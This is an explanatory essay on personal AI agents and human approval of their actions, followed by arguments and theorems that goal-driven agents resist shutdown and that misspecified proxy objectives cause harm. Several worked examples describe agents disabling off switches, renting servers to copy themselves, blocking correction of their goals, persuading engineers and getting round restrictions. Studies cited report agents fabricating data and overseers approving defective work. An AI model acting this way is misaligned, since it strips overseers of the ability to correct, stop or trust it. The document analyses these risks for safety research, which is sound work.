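Companies now sell agents to the general public. OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company extended them to the $20 plan on December 2. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Meta launched its competing agent, Muse, also in September. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

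A few weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. Neither this figure nor the number of accounts set up measures how much people let Muse do without asking them first.

The companies' descriptions mix the two designs. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants with "ongoing responsibilities" that look for ways to help before the user asks. In one example, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and checks the shop's price-match policy. The Dot watches prices like an agent with a standing goal, but like a tool, it waits for the user's approval before starting the refund request. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) likewise promises that each person decides how much access their Muse gets.

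Companies have a strong commercial incentive to give AI tools goals and let them act. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to earn more per user than the company's apps. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AI companies build agents because users want them and investors find them exciting.

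Agents also face obstacles that tools that only give advice don't. Forlini explains that Dots need so much computing power that OpenAI waited for cheaper models before offering them more widely. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy has threatened to delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

### What a person adds

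Agents can now finish long jobs without help. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five runs in which an agent carried out a research project and produced a draft after 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work. The logs contain no research advice from people and no requests for permission. The agents made small mistakes. In three runs, an agent mistook an old message for a new instruction and gave itself up to 260 extra seconds.

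In two longer case studies, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found that agents could do all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven people surveyed had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. Human experts were still useful as critics. One expert objected that one paper used a small training set with little justification. The agent's own review instead criticized the paper's finding as nearly true by definition. Another expert found the other paper "riddled with irrelevant engineering details".

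These projects had no comparison group in which a person supervised the same agent. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents produced worse work and often hid this by fabricating data. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) tested office tasks that depend on many files, and compared autonomous agents with 20 experts who could use agents as assistants. The experts met more of the scoring criteria at every level of difficulty. But they could do much of the work themselves, so the result measures the value of a skilled colleague, not of someone who only approves an agent's actions. The leading models have also improved since both comparisons.

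A randomised experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants went through a simulated day with 18 agent actions. One group approved actions individually, another used an automatic mode that still referred some actions to them, and a third wrote four rules in advance. In the initial sample, these groups had 34, 44 and 16 people. The rules blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than individual approval (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points less than the automatic mode (4.4 to 33.5).

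The paper's figures imply that individual approval blocked about 6 points more overreach than the automatic mode and let through about 3 points fewer of the necessary actions. With groups this small, both differences could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that approving every action is much safer than approving a selection, though it suggests that people write poor rules in advance.

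People also approve things they shouldn't. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents whose work sometimes contained defects that produced no visible error. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed such a defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

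*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approval becomes a formality, the system is in practice more autonomous than its settings suggest. It recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. Testers can also insert proposals that are wrong but harmless, see whether reviewers notice, and block the proposals before they take effect.

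Approval is more valuable when the person knows something the system doesn't. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists examples of such knowledge: the user's context, preferences and expertise, and requirements that change during the work. If the traveller's meeting has moved to Tuesday, for example, they can reject all three flights after one glance at the table, but that glance won't reveal an error in the program that calculated the fares. This favours a system that asks the user about goals and major commitments, and leaves technical checking to tests that don't depend on a tired reviewer.

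### How the 2012 forecasts turned out

Karnofsky expected AGI to arrive as a tool, and for about a decade the forecast looked good. The most general AI systems were chatbots that answered a prompt and then did nothing until the next one. By 2026, that description no longer fit the leading products. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* had predicted that tools wouldn't "remain mere tools for long", citing the speed and capability of automatic cars and trading programs. Another wrote that the technology for a tool AGI could also be used to build an agent. This was a good forecast, since Dots are a feature of ChatGPT and run on the same family of models.

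Karnofsky also made more specific predictions in his correspondence with Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He wrote that people don't connect software to an acting agent until they are very confident that it is safe. They have since done so with much less confidence, and agents have deleted users' files by mistake. He thought connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". It wasn't easy, but several companies were tempted enough to spend years building self-driving cars, and Waymo's robotaxis now carry passengers.

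He doubted that trial and error could produce a general intelligence, because it would need a perfect simulation of the real world to practise in. He expected researchers to work out how people make predictions and then run that method on better hardware. Instead, developers trained neural networks to predict huge amounts of text, without first understanding human prediction or simulating the world. Branwen regarded the danger of agent-like behaviour inside a tool as mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early large language model, proved good at imitating agents after learning only to predict text.

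The Singularity Institute was right to expect agents, but it assumed that a central utility function would drive them. The success of Dots and Muse doesn't confirm this assumption, since a product can act for its user without maximising any one score. Drexler's forecast also has a mixed record. According to Branwen's summary, Drexler predicted that narrow tools would win out economically despite the advantages of agents. General models have displaced many narrow tools, though companies still give these models limited jobs.

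Tallinn's forecasts have held up best. He expected developers to use an early AGI as a programmer on its own successor, and *Aren't AIs just tools?* reports that in July 2025 two OpenAI researchers described using their latest agent to train a better version of itself. He also warned that anyone could turn a tool into an agent with a trivial "master" program. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, a management program kept each research agent going with fixed messages, including twelve instructions to resume after it reached a usage limit. This produced a set of research papers rather than the disaster Tallinn feared, but he had a far more capable system in mind.

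Tallinn also asked whether competing groups would face enormous pressure to cut the time their systems spend waiting for people. In Karnofsky and Tallinn, Karnofsky answered yes, but said this pressure didn't seem very relevant. He assumed that the first reckless group to switch on such a system would probably win before any competition developed. In fact, several companies are competing to sell agents to the public, and each can make its product faster by asking for approval less often.

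## The case that a goal gives an AI incentives of its own

People can control an agent by approving its actions. They can also switch it off, which works even when nobody has time to review every step. Many AI safety researchers think an agent with a fixed utility function will often have a reason to prevent shutdown, even if its goal has nothing to do with staying on.

### Why finishing a task favours staying on

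Suppose a maximiser has a single task. It gets a utility of 1 if it finishes and 0 if it doesn't, and it will finish unless someone stops it first. There is a 10% chance that someone will. It can disable its off switch at a cost of 0.01. Its options have these expected utilities:

- Allow shutdown: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- Prevent shutdown: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

The maximiser therefore disables the switch. It chooses by comparing two numbers, as the travel assistant does when it ranks flights. Its goal doesn't mention survival, and it doesn't need anything like a fear of death.

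More generally, let q be the probability that someone stops the system, V the utility it expects if it keeps running, W the utility it expects if someone stops it, and c the cost of prevention. Preventing shutdown has the higher expected utility when

q × (V − W) > c.

In the example, the left side is 0.1, so the maximiser would give up any amount less than a tenth of its task's value to stay switched on.

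An engineer might want to stop the system because the task was a mistake, but the function assigns 0 to an unfinished task whatever the engineer's reason. A system that was unsure what its users wanted could treat the engineer's decision as evidence, but this one was given its objective directly and has nothing to learn about it from the decision.

### From one chess robot to most goals

Computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented this argument at a 2008 conference with the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play any more games once someone turns it off, so it will act to prevent that (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) writes that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this, while some adults in lecture audiences had stood up and shouted.

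The robot has other incentives too. Faster code would help it in every future game, so it has a reason to improve itself. Extra computers and energy would also help, and its goal gives no weight to their current owners. It also has a reason to protect its utility function, because a future version that preferred checkers would play less chess. Omohundro allows for some exceptions to this. For example, an agent might gain from adding a taste for revenge to its utility function and showing its rivals the change, since the threat could deter attacks.

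Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives". *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, a 2013 version of the argument, defines them as tendencies that a system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts them. A designer can try to add such a contradiction. If the function in the shutdown example subtracted 1 for disabling the switch, doing so would score −0.01 and the maximiser would leave the switch alone. But it might then persuade the engineer not to press the switch, which the penalty doesn't cover. Omohundro expects a capable system to find many ways around such restrictions, such as building another program to do what it is forbidden to do itself.

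The argument assumes that advanced AI systems will be maximisers. Omohundro expects this because agents that are not maximisers can lose resources and gain nothing in return. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in a circle. Competitors would exploit such flaws, and a system able to inspect its own code would remove them. However, an agent loses little from flaws that nobody exploits, and removing them takes effort. So it is doubtful that every capable system will become a maximiser, though developers could still build one on purpose.

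Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the general claim its usual name, instrumental convergence. The claim is that some intermediate goals make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals, reasoning better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

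He also points out that software need not value its own survival the way people do. If a program can copy itself, losing one copy may hardly matter as long as another pursues the same goal. Keeping the goal is then more important than keeping any particular machine running.

### What the theorems about power prove

Omohundro and Bostrom relied on examples and informal reasoning. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved related results about Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. In this model, an agent's actions move it among a finite set of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that earn the most reward over time.

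The theorems keep the environment fixed and vary the goal by shuffling a reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way. One action "tends" to be optimal over another if it is optimal under at least as many of these shuffles as the other.

For example, suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of four states, and it is off in one and running in the other three. If the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them. The off state gets the reward of 4 in six of these, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward accepts shutdown in six cases and avoids it in 18. With a hundred possible final states, it would accept shutdown in 1% of cases.

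In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Turner and colleagues show that most reward functions therefore favour avoiding immediate death, even though most are unrelated to the game's usual score. The result depends on the agent being patient, because an agent with a discount factor of 0 considers only the next state and ignores the options beyond it.

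The paper defines power as the average reward an agent could obtain across many goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent in a state it can never leave has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two such states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

However, seeking more power isn't always optimal. In one of the paper's small environments, an action that leads to a state with a power of 3/4 is optimal for only a third of reward functions. For the rest, going to that state is a detour, and the optimal action leads to a state with a power of 2/3.

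The theorems compare each distribution over reward functions with its own shuffles, so they hold for any initial distribution, even one that gives a single function a probability of 1. This approach makes them very general but limits what they can be used to predict. If 18 of 24 shuffles favour avoiding shutdown, that doesn't mean a trained system has a 75% chance of avoiding it, because developers don't choose its reward by shuffling numbers. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that this may be hard.

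The theorems also concern optimal policies in environments the agent can fully observe. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the analysis to near-optimal policies, but a trained system may be far from optimal, so only experiments can settle how it responds to shutdown. The claim that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others is only a conjecture in the 2019 paper.

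### When the best plan is to build an agent

These arguments concern systems that already act, but Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a planning tool could lead to the same problem. Suppose its users ask how best to achieve a goal with the resources they control. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be better at the job than anything else they have. For many goals, the best plan could therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

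The travel assistant, for example, could propose buying flight B today, for a score of −380, or it could propose that the traveller hand over a credit card and let it watch the fares all week. If it predicts that the second plan would get B for 260 euros, that plan scores −340 and ranks first. This can happen even if the tool has no desire to act. Drexler's rule that an adviser should score a plan as if the client had already followed it doesn't help, because the problem is in the plan and not in how the tool presents it.

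A commenter objected that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop would not create an agent, because the agent would keep going. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't prevent the tool from suggesting a plan that creates an agent. The assistant can print its proposal and halt as instructed, and the agent starts running when the traveller hands over the card. To prevent this, the instruction would have to limit the plan's consequences, which is much harder than telling a program when to stop searching.

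The objection holds for Google Maps, which the same commenter cited. Google Maps searches only over roads, so it can't choose a plan that puts it in charge of the car. Armstrong's argument applies only if a tool searches over plans that include the tool itself and has a model of the world in which it can affect the outcome. Karnofsky's pseudocode meets the first condition because it loops over all possible actions.

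Armstrong said the argument certainly works in a toy example, and that the real question is how far it generalises. The traveller can also read the plan and refuse to hand over the card. This protection is weaker if the plan is long and creates an agent only as a side effect, or if it gradually leads people to follow all the tool's advice. In those cases, people may not notice they are approving an agent.

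### What makes the incentive stronger or weaker

The inequality q × (V − W) > c shows what to look for in a particular system. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the traveller will uninstall the assistant before the next trip. The assistant finds trips that score 40 points higher than those the traveller would find alone, and its utility function scores the traveller's trips no matter who books them. It can spend 10 euros of the traveller's money to rent a server and keep a copy of itself running there with access to the traveller's accounts.

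| What the assistant scores or faces | Expected gain from staying on | Cost | Rents the server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next trip only | 0.1 × 40 = 4 | 10 | No |
| All future trips, with γ = 0.9 | 0.1 × 400 = 40 | 10 | Yes |
| The next trip of each of 1,000 customers who share the assistant | 0.1 × 40,000 = 4,000 | 10 | Yes |
| All future trips, but its model of the world leaves out the assistant | 0, as far as it can calculate | 10 | No |
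| All future trips, but security raises the cost of the copy | 0.1 × 400 = 40 | 50 | No |

A longer time horizon increases the gain because staying on improves every later trip as well. The total gain is 40 + 36 + 32.4 and so on, or 400.

Widening the scope of the goal has a similar effect. With 1,000 customers, the assistant has a strong incentive to stay on even if it looks only one trip ahead. But a narrow goal can still be unsafe. Bostrom imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using resources to recount them, because each count makes success slightly more certain. It keeps counting only while the added certainty is worth more than any penalty for counting. An assistant that loses one point per check would soon stop verifying a ticket.

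Whether the assistant has a reason to resist shutdown also depends on how the function scores what happens afterwards. If a better assistant would replace it and improve each trip by 60 points instead of 40, staying on would make the traveller's trips worse, so the current assistant would have no reason to resist. The original formula for flights can favour shutdown. Every flight has a negative score, so if the programmer assigns 0 to "no booking", being off scores higher than booking any flight. Adding a thousand points to each flight would reverse this.

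An assistant without a model of itself can't predict that its removal would affect future trips, so it might recommend its own removal by accident. If asked to find money for a fare, it could suggest cancelling several subscriptions, including its own. A model of itself would prevent this mistake, but it would also let the assistant calculate what it gains by staying on.

Finally, the assistant has an incentive to resist only if the expected gain exceeds what it loses by trying. If renting the server had only a 20% chance of keeping the assistant running, the expected gain over all future trips would fall from 40 points to 8, less than the 10 points lost by renting it. Good security therefore reduces the incentive to resist as well as the opportunity. It gives less protection against a more capable system, which may find a method that loses fewer points and that the security team didn't anticipate.

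### From having a goal to seeking power

Several philosophers accept that power is useful for many goals but deny that agents will therefore seek it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, yet few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would likewise be foolish to develop advanced technology first.

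Gallow also proves that in any one-off choice between two actions, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either one. This is because for every set of desires that favours the first action by some margin, an equally probable set favours the second by the same margin. Gallow does find that random desires make an agent more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more choices later. But an unusual and disruptive agent might leave more to chance by surviving than by shutting down.

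This makes it harder to extend the shutdown calculation to "almost any goal", but it doesn't contradict the calculation itself, which specifies a goal instead of drawing one at random.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the general claim by looking at sequences of choices. An agent that survives can usually do nothing, and Tarsney assumes that doing nothing leads to the same results as being destroyed. Survival then gives the agent every prospect that destruction would, plus some others. This larger set is no worse under any goal and better under some, so an agent with random goals is more likely to choose survival. The argument fails if the agent cares whether it is off or merely idle, as Gallow's agents may, because the two results then differ.

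Tarsney also shows that it is not always possible to rank two positions by power in a sense that predicts behaviour. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to get an outcome it likes, to the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 rather than 1/3.

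Instrumental convergence predicts more about an agent's behaviour when the agent could gain almost complete control, because that would serve nearly every goal better than having little influence. It predicts less in a world of many competing powers, where seeking control is risky and closes off other options. The argument is therefore much weaker for a travel assistant than for the hypothetical systems that worry Bostrom.

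Even an agent that seeks some power may not seek enough to cause a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which want power but don't usually try to destroy every rival, partly because they may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Thorstad (2026) similarly notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that although money would help people achieve many of their goals, most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it. To show that AI is likely to disempower humanity, one would have to show that its other values are too weak to restrain it.

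This is a good reply if the system has such values, but not if it is a maximiser whose function contains only price and travel time, since nothing in that function counts against harming people. Thorstad doubts that advanced systems will have goals this crude. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that a language model can recognise a harmful reading of its instructions, but it is weaker evidence of what a system would do, because a model's stated choices can differ from its behaviour.

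Thorstad also objects to using Turner's theorems as a forecast. If designers replaced the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever, the same counting method would imply that most agents prefer to go there. Either the problem has an easy solution, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Thorstad thinks a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, in which case the number of states doesn't tell us much about ordinary shutdown either.

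Shuffling values has a related problem. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the numbers were swapped, but this doesn't mean the person could easily have turned out that way. Training similarly makes some goals far more likely than others. Dreamland doesn't change the original shutdown calculation, however, because an agent that counts sheep forever still gets 0 for its unfinished task.

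Tarsney agrees that the goals of real systems may not be close to random, and does not claim that they will be hard to align. But Tarsney thinks even a 50% chance that a superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry.

Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent has no reason to keep its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to anything it wants. In a forum discussion of the paper, a commenter replied that developers will probably build systems that judge the future by their present values. The travel assistant that scores all future trips works this way. If the traveller corrects the value of an hour from 20 euros to 15, the assistant will start choosing A over B. Under its present function, this loses 20 points per trip, or 200 in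 total at γ = 0.9, so the assistant has a reason to block the correction.

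## The case that a fixed objective cannot be specified well enough

A travel assistant that blocks corrections to its utility function does little harm if the function is right. Many researchers doubt that anyone can get the function right, and some have tried to prove that even small mistakes become dangerous when a system searches hard enough for the highest score.

### A flight nobody can catch

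Suppose the assistant widens its search and finds flight D, which costs 120 euros and takes 6 hours. Its score is −(120 + 20 × 6) = −240, far above B's −380. But D leaves the traveller only fifteen minutes to change terminals, which is not enough time. The assistant ranks D first because it uses the travel time in the timetable and its formula has no term for missed connections.

Itineraries like D tend to rank at the top of the list because an impossible connection involves almost no waiting, which makes the trip look short. Suppose one itinerary in a hundred has such a connection and always outranks the sound ones, and that booking it leaves the traveller 300 points worse off than booking a typical sound one.

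| Itineraries searched | Gain if all are sound | Chance that the top one is impossible | Average real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | −3 |
| 10 | 60 | 10% | 26 |
| 100 | 100 | 63% | −154 |
| 1,000 | 130 | over 99.9% | −300 |

Searching ten itineraries helps the traveller, but searching a hundred harms them, even though the top score keeps rising. The gains in the second column are made up, but any gains that grow this slowly would produce a similar pattern.

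AI researchers use the term "proxy objective" for the objective a system actually optimises, because it stands in for what people want. Misspecification is any difference between the two. The table illustrates Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proxy can fail in this way even if it fits people's values well on ordinary options. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a positive correlation between a proxy and a goal doesn't show that maximising the proxy will maximise the goal.

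A proxy's rarest and largest errors largely determine how soon a wider search starts to do harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws this conclusion from recent mathematical work. If flights differ by hundreds of points in real value and the proxy is never off by more than ten, the assistant can safely search any number of flights. But if one listing in a thousand drops a digit, so that a 1,500-euro fare appears as 150, a wide search will mostly select misprints.

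In the worst case, further optimisation makes the true result steadily worse. Maier and colleagues consider this a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because any proxy for human preferences leaves so much unconstrained. This is a judgement, since the proofs cover only particular families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues also argue that nobody can predict when optimisation will start making the true result worse, because that would require a formula for the true goal. This argument is harder to dispute, though people may still notice the decline afterwards.

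### Leaving out one thing people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when an objective omits something, as the flight formula does. A person cares about L attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only J of them (J < L). More of any attribute is always better, but resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to give up some of one attribute to get more of another.

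Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective. Suppose none of the four values can fall below 0 and the system starts from the first row below.

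| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Diversity and well-being end at their minimum because the system can improve its score by giving up a little more of either and using the freed resources to raise revenue, as long as there is any left to give up.

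The main theorem gives two conditions under which the damage has no limit. The first, which the paper calls compactness, is roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually drives utility below any given level, no matter which attributes the objective includes or how the robot searches.

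In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth reviews this model and argues that compactness is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. In one example, the value of the world is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A system that maximises happiness alone ends up at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. This is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), with a value of 6, but a small gain if it started at (2, 2), with a value of 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why only the first goes badly.

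The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. A proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth replaces compactness with a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. For example, a traveller's current trips usually get them to their meetings, and trips that never did would be worse at any price. If this condition holds, a system that keeps optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than at the start. Neth explains the danger better, but still gives no estimate of how long it takes for people to become worse off.

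Neth also objects that the model covers only proxies that leave out something people value. A proxy could instead include everything they value but weight it wrongly, as the assistant does if it counts an hour as worth 20 euros when the traveller values it at 15. Or a proxy could measure something that usually accompanies the goal, such as an airline's star rating.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to avoid the damage within their model. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy rises only when true utility does. For example, the assistant could compare only flights with equally safe connections. But someone would first have to think of connections, and in practice the list of attributes that matter is long and partly unknown.

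The other remedy is to replace the objective regularly. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, they can keep updating its objective to the attributes that matter most at the moment, and utility improves with each step. Neth replies that this requires measuring how much each attribute matters, and people who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests stopping optimisation when things seem to be getting worse. Either remedy works only if the system accepts a new objective or lets people switch it off, which a maximiser may have reasons to prevent.

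### How much a designer would have to write down

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) allow for other kinds of error and ask how much information a designer must supply to make an objective safe. Their results apply to consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them.

The flight formula is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes. An action-based objective, which Marklund and colleagues call deontological, could instead score each booking by how closely it matches what an experienced travel agent would have done. Travel agents don't book fifteen-minute connections between terminals, so the assistant would learn not to book them either. But it would also miss good routes that travel agents don't know. Marklund and colleagues point out that scoring outcomes lets a designer reward a cure for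 cancer without knowing how to find one.

In this model, a true reward function scores each outcome between −1 and 1 according to what the designer wants. The agent doesn't know this function. It receives a proxy reward function, learns how the world works, and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. The first is an agent with no information about the world or the designer's wishes, such as a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. The robot falls over and stays there, which is useless but harmless. The best average reward from such an agent is the contemporary value, V₀. The second baseline is a superintelligent agent that maximises a function unrelated to anyone's wishes. It might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable, so its best average reward, the primordial value V̄, is likely to be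 much lower than V₀.

A catastrophe is an average true reward below some threshold V† between these baselines. This is broader than the word suggests, because if V† equals V₀, any system that does even slightly worse than the robot on the floor counts as catastrophic.

The main theorem gives the least information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

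Here p is the agent's average chance of achieving the most achievable outcome if it tries. σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second baseline. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two weighted coins are when they come up heads with the given probabilities.

The factor D reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome, and 1/p accounts for outcomes that turn out to be unachievable. If each itinerary has a one-in-a-thousand chance of still being available, the traveller needs a list of about a thousand good ones to be reasonably sure of getting one.

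Suppose, for example, that the threshold is 0.5, the other coin's probability is 0.001 and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, so the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A designer could easily supply that much. Marklund and colleagues estimate a far larger figure for an agent that maintains a company's software, because describing one complete future of prompts, data and logs might take terabytes, and the designer might need to list millions or billions of such futures.

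But the theorem requires only enough information to narrow the possibilities down to safe futures, not a full description of each one. This comes to terabytes only if almost no possible future is safe. That might be true if the possibilities include every random string of data, but a designer could exclude random data with one short rule. The theorem assumes that no such rule helps. It treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent, so an agent that learned that a missed connection in Paris is bad would learn nothing about one in Frankfurt.

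A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups and letting the agent generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. The agent could then learn that all missed connections are bad, but not infer that missed trains probably are too. Marklund and colleagues argue that the required information could still be enormous, and leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work. That omission is the biggest gap in their argument, because people and machine-learning systems generalise all the time.

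The theorems also assume that what people value is unrelated to what is achievable, that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the world, and that the agent finds the policy with the highest possible score. According to the abstract, the results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, but that doesn't mean they apply to every system trained on such an objective. Companies often stop training early and then freeze the system, after which it no longer explicitly optimises the objective, according to the paper's conclusion.

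The paper's other main result, Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. However little information the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some limit on the agent's optimisation that together give better results than the useless but harmless baseline, provided that some of the best uninformed policies are sometimes better than others. In the flight table, the assistant does best when it searches about ten itineraries and does harm at a hundred. But the law establishes only that a suitable limit exists, not where it is, and the gain could be tiny.

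### Wrong about one state in four

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how accurate a proxy has to be before people can rule out disaster. In their first example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. Turning slows a train down, and the trains crash if both turn, so people prefer both to go straight.

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
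|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four states, but it chooses the crash. More generally, suppose there are |X| possible states and developers can guarantee only that the agent's values differ from people's in at most a share β of them. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic proxy can meet this standard whenever β is at least 1/|X|, meaning that the standard allows even one error. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, so developers would have to ensure that the agent values every one of them correctly.

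The requirement is looser if people rate some states as perfect, with a value of 1. A crash that the agent wrongly rates at 1 then only ties with those states. The agent is certain to choose the crash only if it also underrates every perfect state. If people's values take at least three different levels, a catastrophic proxy therefore needs at least one more error than there are perfect states. With 300 perfect states out of 1,000, that means at least 301 errors.

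Even in this exception, an agent with one error could break the tie in favour of the crash. Cross and colleagues call a function catastrophic only if it leads to the worst outcome however the agent optimises it, so they don't apply the word to this agent's value function.

These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Suppose one of the four states at the railway junction is chosen at random and given a random value between 0 and 1. The crash gets the highest value only if it is the state chosen and its new value is above 0.9. The probability of that is 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5%. The danger can be greater when there are more states. If the best of a million states is worth 0.9 and 1% of them get random values, about 1,000 of the wrong values will exceed 0.9. The state with the highest score will then almost certainly be one with a wrong value,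 though not necessarily a disaster.

Training errors aren't random like this. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which may make an isolated error like the one at the junction unlikely. Cross and colleagues note that calculating the probability of such an error would require further assumptions about what training favours. They still recommend limiting optimisation, for example with quantilizers, which choose among the better-scoring actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

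The paper also takes up Neth's suggestion to study proxies that include everything people value but trade it off wrongly. A restaurant's agent might have an objective that counts both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but gives satisfaction so little weight that the agent serves as many terrible meals as possible. Such an agent still won't choose an option if another is better in every respect. Among flights A, B and C, a wrong value for an hour can lose the traveller at most 50 points, the difference between B and C. Choosing flight D loses far more, because the formula leaves out connections entirely.

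Adding a term to the objective can also cause problems. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay in an intermediate state or go on to its real goal, after which it spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and each full cycle takes 200 steps, so the agent averages 0.5 points per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the agent 5 points for every step in the intermediate state, it will stay there and never reach the goal.

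### How real systems exploit their scores

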